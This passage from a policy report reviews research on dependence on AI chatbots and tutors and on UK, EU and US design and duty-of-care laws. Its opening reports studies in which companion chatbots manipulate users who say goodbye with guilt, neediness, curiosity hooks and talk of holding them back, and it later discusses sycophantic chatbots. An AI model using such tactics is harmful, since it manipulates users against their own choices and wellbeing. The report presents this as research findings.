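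The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and some described the chatbot physically holding the user back.

To see whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. After a plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. They stayed for 42 seconds after a needy reply ("I exist solely for you, remember?"). When the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Curiosity explained the extra engagement after that last reply, and anger led people to write more messages, often to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra engagement. In a sample of conversations that continued,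 three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving.

This is good evidence that a design choice changes use, which is the first thing a regulator has to establish, but it does not show dependence. The longest average delay was about a minute and a half, and only 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of real chats contained a goodbye. The tactics may even drive people away. In a later experiment they made people more inclined to quit the app, and coercive and needy messages were among those with the strongest effect.

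### Companions that ease loneliness

De Freitas also co-wrote the main study on the other side, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), which found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, apparently because users felt heard.

Trials that looked for relief over several weeks have been less encouraging. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 new students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

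*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared 21 days of daily chats with a companion chatbot to 21 days of word games and found no overall difference in loneliness or in relationships with family and friends. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that in a trial with the same design, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

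The most likely way to reconcile these results is that a conversation eases loneliness for a while, but the relief does not build up. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern with mood, which improved after chats with the friendlier versions, but by less as the weeks went on. Four weeks of those chats had no detectable effect on loneliness, anxiety or depression.

### The dispute over "addiction"

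*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) treats compulsive chatbot use as a behavioural addiction, like gambling. It uses Reddit posts to distinguish addiction to role-play, to companionship and to endless questioning. It relies on forums because cases are relatively rare. Forum posts can show that some people feel unable to stop, but not how many people do or what else was going on in their lives.

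Others prefer the term "problematic use". *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) adopts it provisionally, because the right clinical label is still uncertain and "addiction" often carries stigma. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) cites warnings in earlier research that the usual scales draw on models of substance abuse, and that heavy use is harmless unless it causes distress or impairment. Suh and colleagues cite critics who also want clear evidence of impaired control.

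Both camps accept that some users are in trouble but disagree, mainly about how much evidence a diagnosis needs. At present the more cautious term fits better. About a quarter of the people who returned for Zhang and colleagues' follow-up had already stopped using Character.AI. Kirk and colleagues see parallels with addiction in the gap between wanting and liking, but they note that making the chatbot even friendlier put people off. They think displacement, where chatting crowds out healthier activities, may describe their results better. They also note that averages from a general population may miss vulnerable users, such as those whose deaths have led to lawsuits.

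The choice of word matters less for law than one might expect from how heatedly people argue about it. A regulator could apply a rule about addictive design without deciding whether anybody has a disorder, because such a rule concerns the product's features.

### Coping and making friends

This research mostly measures mood, loneliness, time spent with chatbots and what people say they want. Very little of it is about lasting abilities, and none of these studies tested whether users had become worse at calming themselves after a bad day, settling a quarrel or getting to know a stranger.

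The closest thing to a test of unaided performance is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a trial that randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most participants used the assistants mainly for practical tasks. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some asked friends or relatives questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Their mood did not measurably worsen.

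AI use seems to have replaced some of these users' contact with other people, and they seem to have resumed that contact when they stopped. If they had lost the ability to cope or to keep up friendships, two weeks without AI should have gone badly. But the trial admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), which could have distorted the comparison.

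More worryingly, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that after three weeks with a chatbot that constantly agreed with them, people were less satisfied with their real social interactions and nearly as likely to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family. Someone who finds friends less rewarding may see less of them and get out of practice at socializing, but nobody has yet followed people long enough to find out whether this happens.

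The randomized trials also mostly recruited adults, who had learned to make friends before they used a chatbot. A 13-year-old who takes every difficult conversation to a companion chatbot may never learn how to have one with a person. None of these trials was designed to detect that kind of failure to acquire a skill.

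## Can a change of design reduce dependence?

A legal duty to change a product's design is worth having only if the change would leave users better off. One large experiment suggests that a design change can do this for schoolwork. Pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam that followed, but pupils whose chatbot gave hints did not. The evidence for other changes is patchier, and at least one restriction that sounded sensible reduced how much students learned.

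### Hints before answers

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment that Fan's synthesis also mentions. Its details matter to anyone drafting a rule. Nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes took part at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher went over a topic on the board, then the pupils practised on set problems and sat an exam without books, notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

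Only the practice period differed between groups. The control group had textbooks and notes. A second group also had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4. The third had a guarded tutor, the same model with much longer instructions. These told it to ask what the pupil had tried, to start with as little help as possible, and never to give the full solution. They also included the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

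| Group | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Each AI group's score is the control group's average plus the difference the researchers estimated after adjusting for pupils' earlier grades. Pupils who used the plain chatbot scored higher in practice and lower in the exam, the pattern Fan describes. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its users' exam scores did not differ significantly from the control group's. The hints therefore prevented a loss, but pupils who got them learned no more than pupils with a textbook.

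The guarded tutor differed from the plain chatbot in two ways: it withheld answers, and it had the correct ones. Copying is a more likely explanation than the chatbot's mistakes for why pupils did worse after using the plain chatbot. It was correct only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems, but they found no evidence that pupils did worse on exam problems that matched the practice problems where it reasoned wrongly. Pupils most often asked it for the answer. The later fractions experiments with GPT-5 also support the copying explanation, since that assistant had every correct solution and people still did worse afterwards.

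The plain chatbot's instructions also said that its goal was to tutor the student. But they required it to follow the student's instructions carefully, and the students told it to give them the answer. If a rule required a homework product only to "support learning", a company could satisfy it by stating that goal in the product's instructions, so the rule would have to describe how the product behaves.

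A regulator also could not rely on what pupils think of the product. Those with the plain chatbot did not believe they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor believed they had done better on the exam than they had. The restriction was easier to enforce in the classroom, where a teacher and a member of staff made sure nobody opened another website. At home, a pupil who gets only a hint from one chatbot can paste the question into another.

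### AI made for teaching

Three trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary classes, over periods from about eight weeks to two school years, and their results seem to conflict. The AI tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations in Sierra Leone and by less than a third as much in Tennessee. At a US university, grades fell by 0.37.

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes the Sierra Leone trial, which covered 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms. Teachers in half of the classrooms used Google's chatbot for half of their mathematics lessons over eight weeks. The teacher set the aims and wrote the opening questions, pupils worked in pairs at one device, and the class then discussed their work. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests. The estimated effect is imprecise (anything from 0.03 to 0.49 is plausible), and pupils who were already good at mathematics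 gained most. The trial compared the whole package with ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers, so the gains can't be attributed to the chatbot alone, as Google and Fab AI acknowledge.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied remedial mathematics sessions in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Some year groups, chosen at random, practised on the learning site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coaches pupils without supplying answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the site's founder, emphasises the 0.14 that the researchers calculate for a full year of active participation. Either way, the gains are about what earlier research would predict for the same site without any AI. The typical pupil sent Khanmigo nothing on two-thirds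 of practice days, and messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the issue is that most students don't use the technology as a good tutor.

The university result is the most alarming, but also the least convincing. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave half of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland an AI assistant for their courses, which had 2,379 students in total. Where instructors taught the same course, grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but the evidence for this was weaker. Recorded participation in online coursework, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

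However, Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. If use was similarly rare in the same-course sections and users accounted for the whole fall in grades, their grades would have had to fall by about two and a half standard deviations on average, enough to take a student from near the top of a class to near the bottom. With so few instructors, chance differences in how they graded and ran their courses may well explain more of the result than the assistant does.

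The same kind of tool can improve learning when instructors design it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations in classes that used such tools. The trial assessed students without access to AI, typically in supervised exams on paper, so it is better evidence of unaided performance than course grades are. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI tutors and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, a US graduate admissions test.

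The studies differed most in who decided that the AI would be used, and for what. In Sierra Leone the teacher built it into the lesson. In Tennessee pupils had to do the practice but could choose whether to talk to the tutor, and in Maryland students could ignore the assistant. The comparison groups also differed, since many Tennessee pupils without Khanmigo were practising on other software.

A more basic limitation for a regulator is that these three trials each compared AI with no AI. None tested two designs of the same product, so they can't show that one design is safer than another. Bastani and colleagues did compare designs, and so did an experiment reported by The Hechinger Report, in which an AI tutor gave some students practice problems matched in difficulty to each student and gave the others a fixed sequence. Students with the matched problems did better on the final exam. The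 tutor's inventor put the difference at six to nine months of schooling, but conceded that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

*Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, 2026) reports on a Stanford review that found only 52 studies able to test cause and effect among 1,686 papers. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or supplied practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Stanford review that reached a similar view, with tools that guide reasoning and discourage copying looking more promising than general-purpose chatbots.

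### Study modes and defaults

A study mode is a setting in a general chatbot that makes it behave more like a tutor. The Sierra Leone classes used Google's version, Guided Learning, and it worked as intended. About 76% of its messages contained a guiding question and 2% gave a direct solution. Pupils focused on getting answers in only 5% of conversations.

Those pupils had a teacher in the room, whereas a pupil working alone can leave Guided Learning by starting an ordinary chat in the same app. So although 69% of pupils in the trial reached the twelve hours the researchers had asked for, we can infer little about how many people would choose such a mode for themselves. Google and Fab AI had expected far lower uptake, because voluntary use of new educational tools is often around 5%.

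In the Maryland trial, instructors could set the assistant to guide students towards an answer, but it gave direct answers by default. Only two instructors ended the term with the guiding mode on. If teachers leave the default alone, a pupil with homework due in the morning is unlikely to look for a harder setting. A law that only required companies to offer a study mode would probably change very little.

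Changing the default also has limits, because it can determine what help pupils get when they ask but can't make them ask. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically; pupils previously had to click on it. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils wrote to it. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme that pupils were supposed to use for an hour a week. They averaged about two minutes in one school district and five in another.

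How much pupils use a tutor matters for judging its harms as well as its benefits. Pupils who ignore a tutor will not become dependent on it, so a product can look safe in a trial just because pupils hardly used it.

### Making users do some of the work first

Friction means deliberately adding effort, for example by making people attempt a problem before they get help. The theory is attractive because missed practice seems to cause most of the loss of skill, and friction restores some practice.

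Oreopoulos and colleagues tested one such design change on more than 6,000 Tennessee pupils in a single mathematics lesson, with a short test about a week later. Some pupils could move on after attempting one question, while others had to watch at least a minute of video and then answer three questions in a row correctly. The researchers separately randomized whether pupils had an AI tutor that guided them without giving answers.

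The stricter rule led pupils to attempt 4.6 more questions in the first exercise and raised the share who got three in a row right by 29 percentage points. Yet the rule alone produced no clear gain a week later. Pupils who had both the rule and the AI scored about three points higher on the question type they had practised than pupils who had only the rule, but the difference was only marginally significant. The AI added about 1.6 minutes to each question, although pupils who had it were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake.

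A second experiment found that students with access to AI scored higher when that access had no added friction. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students a textbook to study for an exam. Some had only the book, some could also use an AI tutor at any time, and some could use it only after a period of reading alone. According to *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, access to AI raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations overall, and students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first. Students with unrestricted access asked about difficulties as they met them, which seems to have worked better than saving them for later.

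These results do not really conflict with the Turkish experiment, because Bastani and colleagues restricted what the chatbot would say, while Fischer and colleagues restricted when students could talk to it. A compulsory wait only delays the explanation that someone stuck on a paragraph needs. A law requiring a waiting period before any AI help would have made the students in the Fischer study worse off.

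Neither experiment tested a design that requires users to justify accepting an AI's answer. This kind of friction suits hospitals better than classrooms. It might keep doctors using their own judgement, but they might also come to treat it as a formality.

Companies have little commercial reason to try such designs. Denton and colleagues note that developers train chatbots on people's momentary preferences, which tend to reward behaviour that saves effort or makes people feel capable. People may like a chatbot less if it asks to see their working first, even when that is better for them. This is a fair argument for requiring such designs by law where their benefit is established.

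### Reminders and limits on memory

Hints and practice rules address learning. For emotional dependence, lawmakers have turned to break reminders, reminders that the user is talking to an AI, and limits on what a chatbot may remember. None of the teaching trials tested these measures, but what is known about emotional dependence gives some reason to doubt that they work.

A break reminder can work only if it appears while the harm is happening and the user then stops. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so a reminder after an hour or two would rarely have appeared. It might reach the few people who chat all night, but they are also the most likely to dismiss it.

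Many dependent users already know that the chatbot is an AI, so they learn nothing new from a reminder. For someone like the companion user who was sad about venting to an AI because they had no one else, the reminder may only repeat a painful fact. It is more useful for a young child, or for someone who has started to believe that a character is real.

Limits on memory could more plausibly reduce dependence, since it is hard to sustain a relationship with something that forgets each conversation. But memory is also useful. Oreopoulos and Low list a tutor's memory of the student among the features that might get pupils to engage. And if a company wiped an existing companion's memory, some users might react much as users did when GPT-4o disappeared.

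The design changes with stronger evidence are less visible to the user. Kirk and colleagues' experiment showed that people are less sad when a conversation ends if the chatbot is designed to build less of a relationship with them, and De Freitas and colleagues showed that people leave sooner when the chatbot says a plain goodbye. The first finding covers a few weeks and the second a few minutes, and neither is evidence about dependence that has already developed.

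### What a rule could require now

The best candidate is a rule requiring products sold for schoolwork to give hints instead of full solutions by default, with a teacher or parent controlling the setting. A large randomized experiment showed both the harm and the remedy. The rule should keep explanations available at any time, given what happened to Fischer and colleagues' students. A ban on companion chatbots pressuring users who say goodbye is also ready to adopt, mainly because it has no downside for users and is based on an observed effect on behaviour. Waiting periods, reminders and memory limits are still guesses, and a legislature that adopts them should fund trials at the same time.

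Extending the hint rule to general chatbots would be much harder. A 15-year-old and an engineer might both ask for the equation of a line through a given point, and requiring both to show their working would annoy the engineer for no proven benefit. Until companies can reliably tell such users apart, pupils will be able to avoid the rule by switching to a general chatbot.

Compliance, at least, would be easy to check. In Turkey, pupils' most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?" An inspector could send that message to a homework product a few hundred times, adding the usual excuses and pleas, and count how often the product gave the full solution.

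## How do age-appropriate design codes work, and what have they changed?

Some laws already control how products behave by default when children use them. The first was the UK's Children's Code, officially the Age Appropriate Design Code, which companies had to follow from September 2021. Large platforms changed many of their settings around that time, and the Code was probably a major reason. But it is part of data protection law, so it mostly controls what companies do with children's data. It may not stop a chatbot from doing a pupil's homework every night, because the chatbot can do that without misusing data.

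### How the UK Code works

Section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018 required the Information Commissioner to write the Code, according to the *Explanatory memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* (2020) by DCMS, the responsible ministry. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was then the UK's data protection regulator. The Code explains how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to under-18s. It is not a separate law, but a company that ignores it will find it harder to show that it has obeyed the GDPR.

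The Code covers online services that process personal data and that children in the UK are likely to use, including services intended for adults. A general chatbot easily fits that description. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, found that chatbot use was more common among children than adults.

The Code, the ICO's *Age appropriate design*, has fifteen standards, and a service must meet all that are relevant to it. It must collect no more data than it needs, share none without a compelling reason, keep location tracking and profiling off by default, and set its other settings to high privacy by default. It must suit its protections to users' ages, explain its use of data in language a child can follow, uphold its own published rules, and make clear to children when a parent is monitoring them. It must also give children easy ways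 to exercise their data rights, and connected toys must comply too. The other four standards, on best interests, impact assessments, detrimental use of data and nudging, are more relevant to dependence and lost skills.

Companies must make the best interests of the child, a phrase from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, a primary consideration in design. This standard is broad enough to include a child's education, and in practice it is also the test for exceptions. A company that wants profiling on by default must show a compelling reason that takes account of the child's interests, and higher advertising income would be unlikely to qualify.

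A company must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks to children and how the company will reduce them. The company has to consider children's different ages, capacities and development needs, so a chatbot company would have to think separately about a 9-year-old and a 16-year-old. But the Code limits the assessment to risks that arise from processing data, and it's not obvious that these include the effect of ready-made answers on how well a pupil learns algebra.

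### How a standard becomes a product change

The standard on detrimental use of data comes closest to regulating addictive design. It bars companies from using children's data in ways that researchers have shown to harm their wellbeing, or that go against official advice. The ICO says in its guidance, *Detrimental use of data*, that it is not an expert on children's health and relies on other bodies' recommendations.

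For autoplay, that advice came from the UK's Chief Medical Officers. They thought the effects of screen time needed more research, but recommended that technology companies take precautions in the meantime and "remove addictive capabilities". The ICO concluded that a feature that uses a child's data to make it hard for them to stop is likely to breach the GDPR's fairness requirement. It told services to avoid autoplay driven by personal data and to let children pause a game without losing their progress. In August 2021, a few weeks before the deadline, YouTube announced it would turn autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17.

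The ICO could rely on precautionary advice from an official body, without proving that autoplay harms children. The same approach could be useful for addressing the loss of skills, where much of the evidence is still thin. But the standard covers only features that use personal data. It would not apply to an app that automatically plays the next episode for every viewer without using their data, though that app may keep a child up just as late.

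The standard on nudging is narrower. Nudging means designing a choice so that people tend to take the option the company prefers, for example by putting a large green "yes" button next to a "no" in small print. The Code forbids nudging children to hand over unnecessary data or weaken their privacy. The ICO's consultation draft, *Age appropriate design* (2019), would also have forbidden nudging them to extend their use of a service, but the ICO dropped this from the final version. *Nudge techniques* recommends but does not require nudging children towards healthy behaviour such as taking breaks. So a companion chatbot could plead with a 14-year-old not to leave without breaching this standard. The apps in De Freitas and colleagues' study pleaded in this way with a simulated user.

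### What companies changed

Wood (2024), in *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, counted 128 changes to children's privacy and safety at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and early 2024. The most in any year was 42, in 2021, when the Code took full effect. Of the 128 changes, 63 were to defaults, such as Instagram's decision in July 2021 to make under-16s' new accounts private, and only 12 of those 63 came before 2021. Wood used to be a deputy commissioner at the ICO and so was partly judging a former employer's work, but the timing makes it very likely that the Code contributed to the changes.

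Wood took the changes from the companies' own announcements. Only eight of the 50 companies that were asked for information replied. None of the announcements credited the Code. They contained only five references to legislation, four to the EU's Digital Services Act and one to an EU directive on audiovisual media. The case for the Code's influence therefore depends on when the changes happened and how well they match its standards.

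*UK Age Appropriate Design Code Assessment* (2024), a paper submitted to Vermont's legislature, found 91 changes at six platforms and attributed them all to the Code. The totals differ partly because the studies cover different services and partly because there is no obvious way to decide what counts as one change. One announcement can include both a major redesign and a minor update.

Neither total measures whether children are better off. Wood acknowledges that a company may make many changes because its settings were bad to begin with, and that teenagers may avoid the new defaults by opening adult accounts. To find out whether the autoplay change helped, someone would have to compare how long children watch, or how well they sleep, with and without the change, and the companies hold most of the viewing data.

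Wood's follow-up, summarised in the 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026), recorded 108 changes between 2024 and 2026 across 70 platforms, including chatbots and games. At the four largest companies, tools that a parent or child has to find and switch on, usually parental controls, had replaced safer defaults as the most common change. There is little independently audited evidence that these tools work or that families use them, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026). Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, argues that companies are putting their effort into whatever is easiest to document, though they may also have already fixed their main defaults. The count of changes includes each new parental control regardless of how many families use it.

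Defaults for children also work only if the service knows which users are children or applies the defaults to everyone. The follow-up found some form of age check on 46 of the 70 platforms. But 52% of children in an ICO survey said they would try to get around an age check, according to MLex's *Over half of children would bypass age checks* (2026).

### The regulator's record

In April 2024 the ICO began a two-year programme to make social media and video platforms follow the Code. Its review of the first year, the ICO's *Children’s code strategy* (2025), gives these results up to the end of May 2025:

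| Area | Platforms the ICO engaged | Platforms that made changes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | 7 | 0 |
| Targeted advertising | 21 | 4 |
| Private profiles by default | 21 | 4 |
| Location tracking | 13 | 4 |
| Age checks | 12 | 2 |

The ICO does not claim credit for all of these changes. Its failure with recommender systems, the software that chooses what a user sees next, matters most for this report, because one of its aims was to stop them from keeping children online in ways that harm them. It invited two platforms to undergo voluntary audits of these systems. Both declined, though they explained more about how the systems work. The ICO also opened an investigation into how TikTok uses teenagers' data to recommend videos. Recommender systems are harder to check than privacy settings, because an inspector can easily see whether a profile is private but cannot tell from outside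 why a feed holds a child's attention.

The review estimated that the changes had affected at least 747,000 children. *Platforms' privacy upgrades have reached millions of children, UK watchdog says* (MLex, 2026) reports that the ICO's figure was close to 5 million child users by August 2026. A child counts as affected simply by using a service that changed something. The ICO said in the review that it did not yet have evidence of how children were experiencing the changes. *More scrutiny for platforms under UK privacy watchdog's work to guard children* (Howse, 2026) reports that the ICO has extended the programme by six months and plans to publish findings on its impact this winter.

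The ICO's largest fines for misusing children's data have concerned under-13s, and none was for a design that kept children online. It fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023. In February 2026 it fined the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur £247,590 (ICO, *Imgur owner MediaLab fined over children's privacy failures*, 2026), and then fined Reddit £14.47 million. TikTok and Reddit both appealed.

The ICO fined Reddit £14.47 million, partly because it allowed teenagers on its site but did not assess the risks to children until 2025 (ICO, *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children's privacy failures*, 2026). A chatbot company that admits teenagers without such an assessment also risks a fine. The maximum is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

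The Code's approach also now has a firmer legal basis. Since 5 February 2026, online services that children are likely to use have had an explicit duty to consider how to protect and support children when deciding how to use their data, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *UK data protection*. The regulator, the ICO, says in *Using children's information* that companies that already follow the Code are likely to meet this duty. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions and powers on 30 September, according to the government's announcement, DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

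### From privacy to compulsive use

Several US states borrowed the British model and extended it beyond data. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 kept the impact assessment and also required companies to consider whether features such as autoplay, notifications and rewards for time spent prolong children's use. The Act also barred manipulative design that leads children to do things the company knows are materially harmful to their wellbeing. A federal court blocked the Act in 2023, before it took effect.

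Maryland's 2024 law turned the best-interests test into a list of harms. A company must not use children's data, or design its product, in a way that benefits the company to a child's detriment and causes a listed harm, such as foreseeable physical injury or severe psychological harm. A child's failure to learn a skill such as algebra is hard to fit under any harm on the list.

Nebraska's 2025 law targets features that increase how often or how long people use a service, such as infinite scrolling. Services must let users turn off the unnecessary ones, and children get the protective settings by default. The rule applies to a feature because of how it affects people's use of the service, whether or not the feature relies on personal data.

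Vermont's law, also passed in 2025 and written to take effect in January 2027, comes closest to addressing the loss of skills. It imposes a minimum duty of care, covering design as well as data, on businesses that process minors' data. A service must not cause reasonably foreseeable compulsive use, which the law defines as repetitive use that materially disrupts a major life activity, including learning, reading or concentrating. Legislators were probably thinking of teenagers who scroll when they should be studying, but the definition could also cover a pupil who takes every algebra answer from a chatbot, since he uses it repetitively and his learning suffers. A court might well find, however, that his use isn't compulsive if he could stop whenever he liked.

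Canada has stayed closer to the original British code. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Children's privacy code* (October 2026) mainly covers consent, impact assessments, privacy settings and profiling, but also prohibits deceptive design.

The European Union deals with both privacy and excessive use. Under Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, online platforms that minors can use must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that recommend making accounts private by default and turning off features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay, push notifications and streaks, which reward people for using an app every day. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply with Article 28. The proposed EU KIDS Act would be binding.

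The guidelines also cover AI features, including chatbots built into a platform. These features should not start automatically, and the platform should not push minors towards them. Minors should be able to turn them off easily and should see warnings that they are dealing with a machine that can be wrong. Keeping a chatbot off until a teenager looks for it may prevent some emotional dependence, because fewer teenagers will start using it. It does not help a pupil who deliberately uses the chatbot to do his homework. Article 28 applies only to services that make users' content public, so it probably does not cover standalone chatbots.

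### Applying the Code to a chatbot

Posos Devrani points out that nobody has updated the UK Code for AI. Much of it would apply to chatbots anyway. A chatbot with teenage users would need high-privacy defaults and an assessment of the risks to children. If it remembers past conversations, it builds up a profile of the child, so its memory would probably have to be off by default unless the company had a compelling reason. A tutor may have such a reason to remember which fractions a pupil gets wrong, but keeping a child talking does not justify a companion chatbot's memory.

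Regulators have so far approached AI companies through their handling of data. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten developers changed their data practices. But data protection law could cover more of what a chatbot does than what a video player does, because a chatbot produces every reply by processing what the user has typed. If a child is logged in, those messages will usually be personal data. A regulator could argue that a companion chatbot breaches the standard on detrimental use of data if it uses a lonely child's confidences to prolong the conversation. The argument is a good one when the harm is emotional dependence, because the company uses the child's data to cause that harm.

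The link between data use and harm is much weaker for lost skills. The pupils in Bastani and colleagues' study probably did worse after using the plain chatbot because it gave them answers, and it would have given anyone the same ones. A homework assistant that asked for no name and stored nothing could meet every privacy standard in the Code and still leave a pupil unable to do algebra.

Official advice that homework tools should give hints before answers would help a little, because the standard on detrimental use covers uses of data that go against government advice on children's welfare. The regulator could then treat a tool that ignored this advice much as the ICO treated autoplay. But the company could still argue that the advice concerns the tool's answers, not its use of data.

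## How do duty-of-care laws for online services work, and do they cover chatbots?

Unlike the Children's Code, a duty of care does not have to depend on how a company uses data, so it could in principle apply to a homework chatbot that stores nothing. The main duty-of-care law for online services is the UK's Online Safety Act 2023. It covers most of the chatbots that children use, but it mostly protects children from particular kinds of content, which do not include correct answers to algebra problems.

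### From workplaces to social media

The duty of care began in the law of negligence. Woods (2018) explains in *A proposal for harm reduction in social media* that Parliament later wrote such duties into statute where judge-made law seemed insufficient. Woods suggested three statutes as models for regulating social media, covering visitors to buildings, environmental protection and employees (the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974).

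The 1974 Act requires employers to protect their workers' health, safety and welfare so far as is reasonably practicable. This duty is general, rather than a list of dangerous machines, and it can cover harm that builds up slowly. For example, regulations made under the Act limit workers' daily exposure to noise and require hearing checks for those at risk, even though one hour in a noisy factory does not make anyone deaf. Losing skills through months of delegating work to AI is a similarly gradual harm.

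Woods developed the idea with William Perrin, a former civil servant who had helped create Ofcom. In *Internet Harm Reduction* (2019), they proposed requiring social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Their fuller paper, *Online harm reduction* (2019), argues that whatever happens on a platform results from the company's decisions about its terms, its software and how much it spends on enforcement.

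Woods and Perrin took their method from pollution control. The regulator and the company would agree on a test for a harm and run it. The company would then spend money on reducing the harm, and they would run the test again. If the harm had not fallen, the regulator could impose sanctions. For a homework assistant, the test could be a mathematics exam that students take without AI.

They also wanted the regulator to act on good evidence of harm before anyone had proved causation, partly because companies update their software too often for long randomized trials. Their list of harms was open-ended and included emotional harm. But they would have regulated only services where users communicate with each other and can show content to the public or a large group. A companion chatbot that talks to one person in private would have fallen outside their proposal, which they wrote before ChatGPT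 existed.

The government adopted the duty of care in a 2019 White Paper. Carnegie UK Trust, the charity that published the proposal, calls the model "radically different" from regulating individual pieces of content. The trust's *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill* was short and concerned systems that may cause harm. Parliament passed an Act of more than 200 sections, which replaced the single general duty with many specific ones, most of them about kinds of content. In 2022 the government also dropped its planned duties on legal material that harms adults. For adults, the Act deals mainly with illegal content, so it does not address Malouf's lost fluency in writing code.

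### What the Act requires

Suppose an app lets users create chatbot characters and share them with each other. The provider must first assess the risk that users will come across illegal content, such as encouragement of suicide. If children are likely to use the app, it must also assess the risks to children of different ages. The Act comes closest to regulating addictive design by requiring this assessment to consider features that affect how much children use the service, and it gives autoplay as an example.

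The provider must then take proportionate measures to reduce those risks, through the app's design or how it runs the service. Ofcom publishes codes of practice with recommended measures, and a provider that adopts them legally counts as complying. For services that use generative AI, Ofcom has pointed to measures such as moderating content and naming a person accountable for compliance. A provider may choose other measures, but must record what they are and how they meet the duty.

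The codes set out what is enough to comply, which helps small developers without a legal department. But they also leave companies little reason to look for harms the codes don't mention. A company that follows the codes has complied even if the harm doesn't fall, whereas Woods and Perrin's cycle of testing would have made it keep working until the harm fell.

The provider must also keep written records of its assessments and measures. Ofcom can investigate and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and can ask a court to block a service that does not comply. In *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for members of Parliament, Woodhouse (2026) notes that Ofcom cannot resolve individual complaints but can use them as evidence about a service. The duties on illegal content have applied since March 2025.

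### When no single message is harmful

The Act defines harm as physical or psychological harm. It names kinds of content that providers must keep from children or handle with care, including pornography, bullying, serious violence and encouragement of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It also covers any other kind of content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. In 2025 Ofcom identified two kinds of content that fit this broader category, content that stigmatises body types and content that promotes depression and despair.

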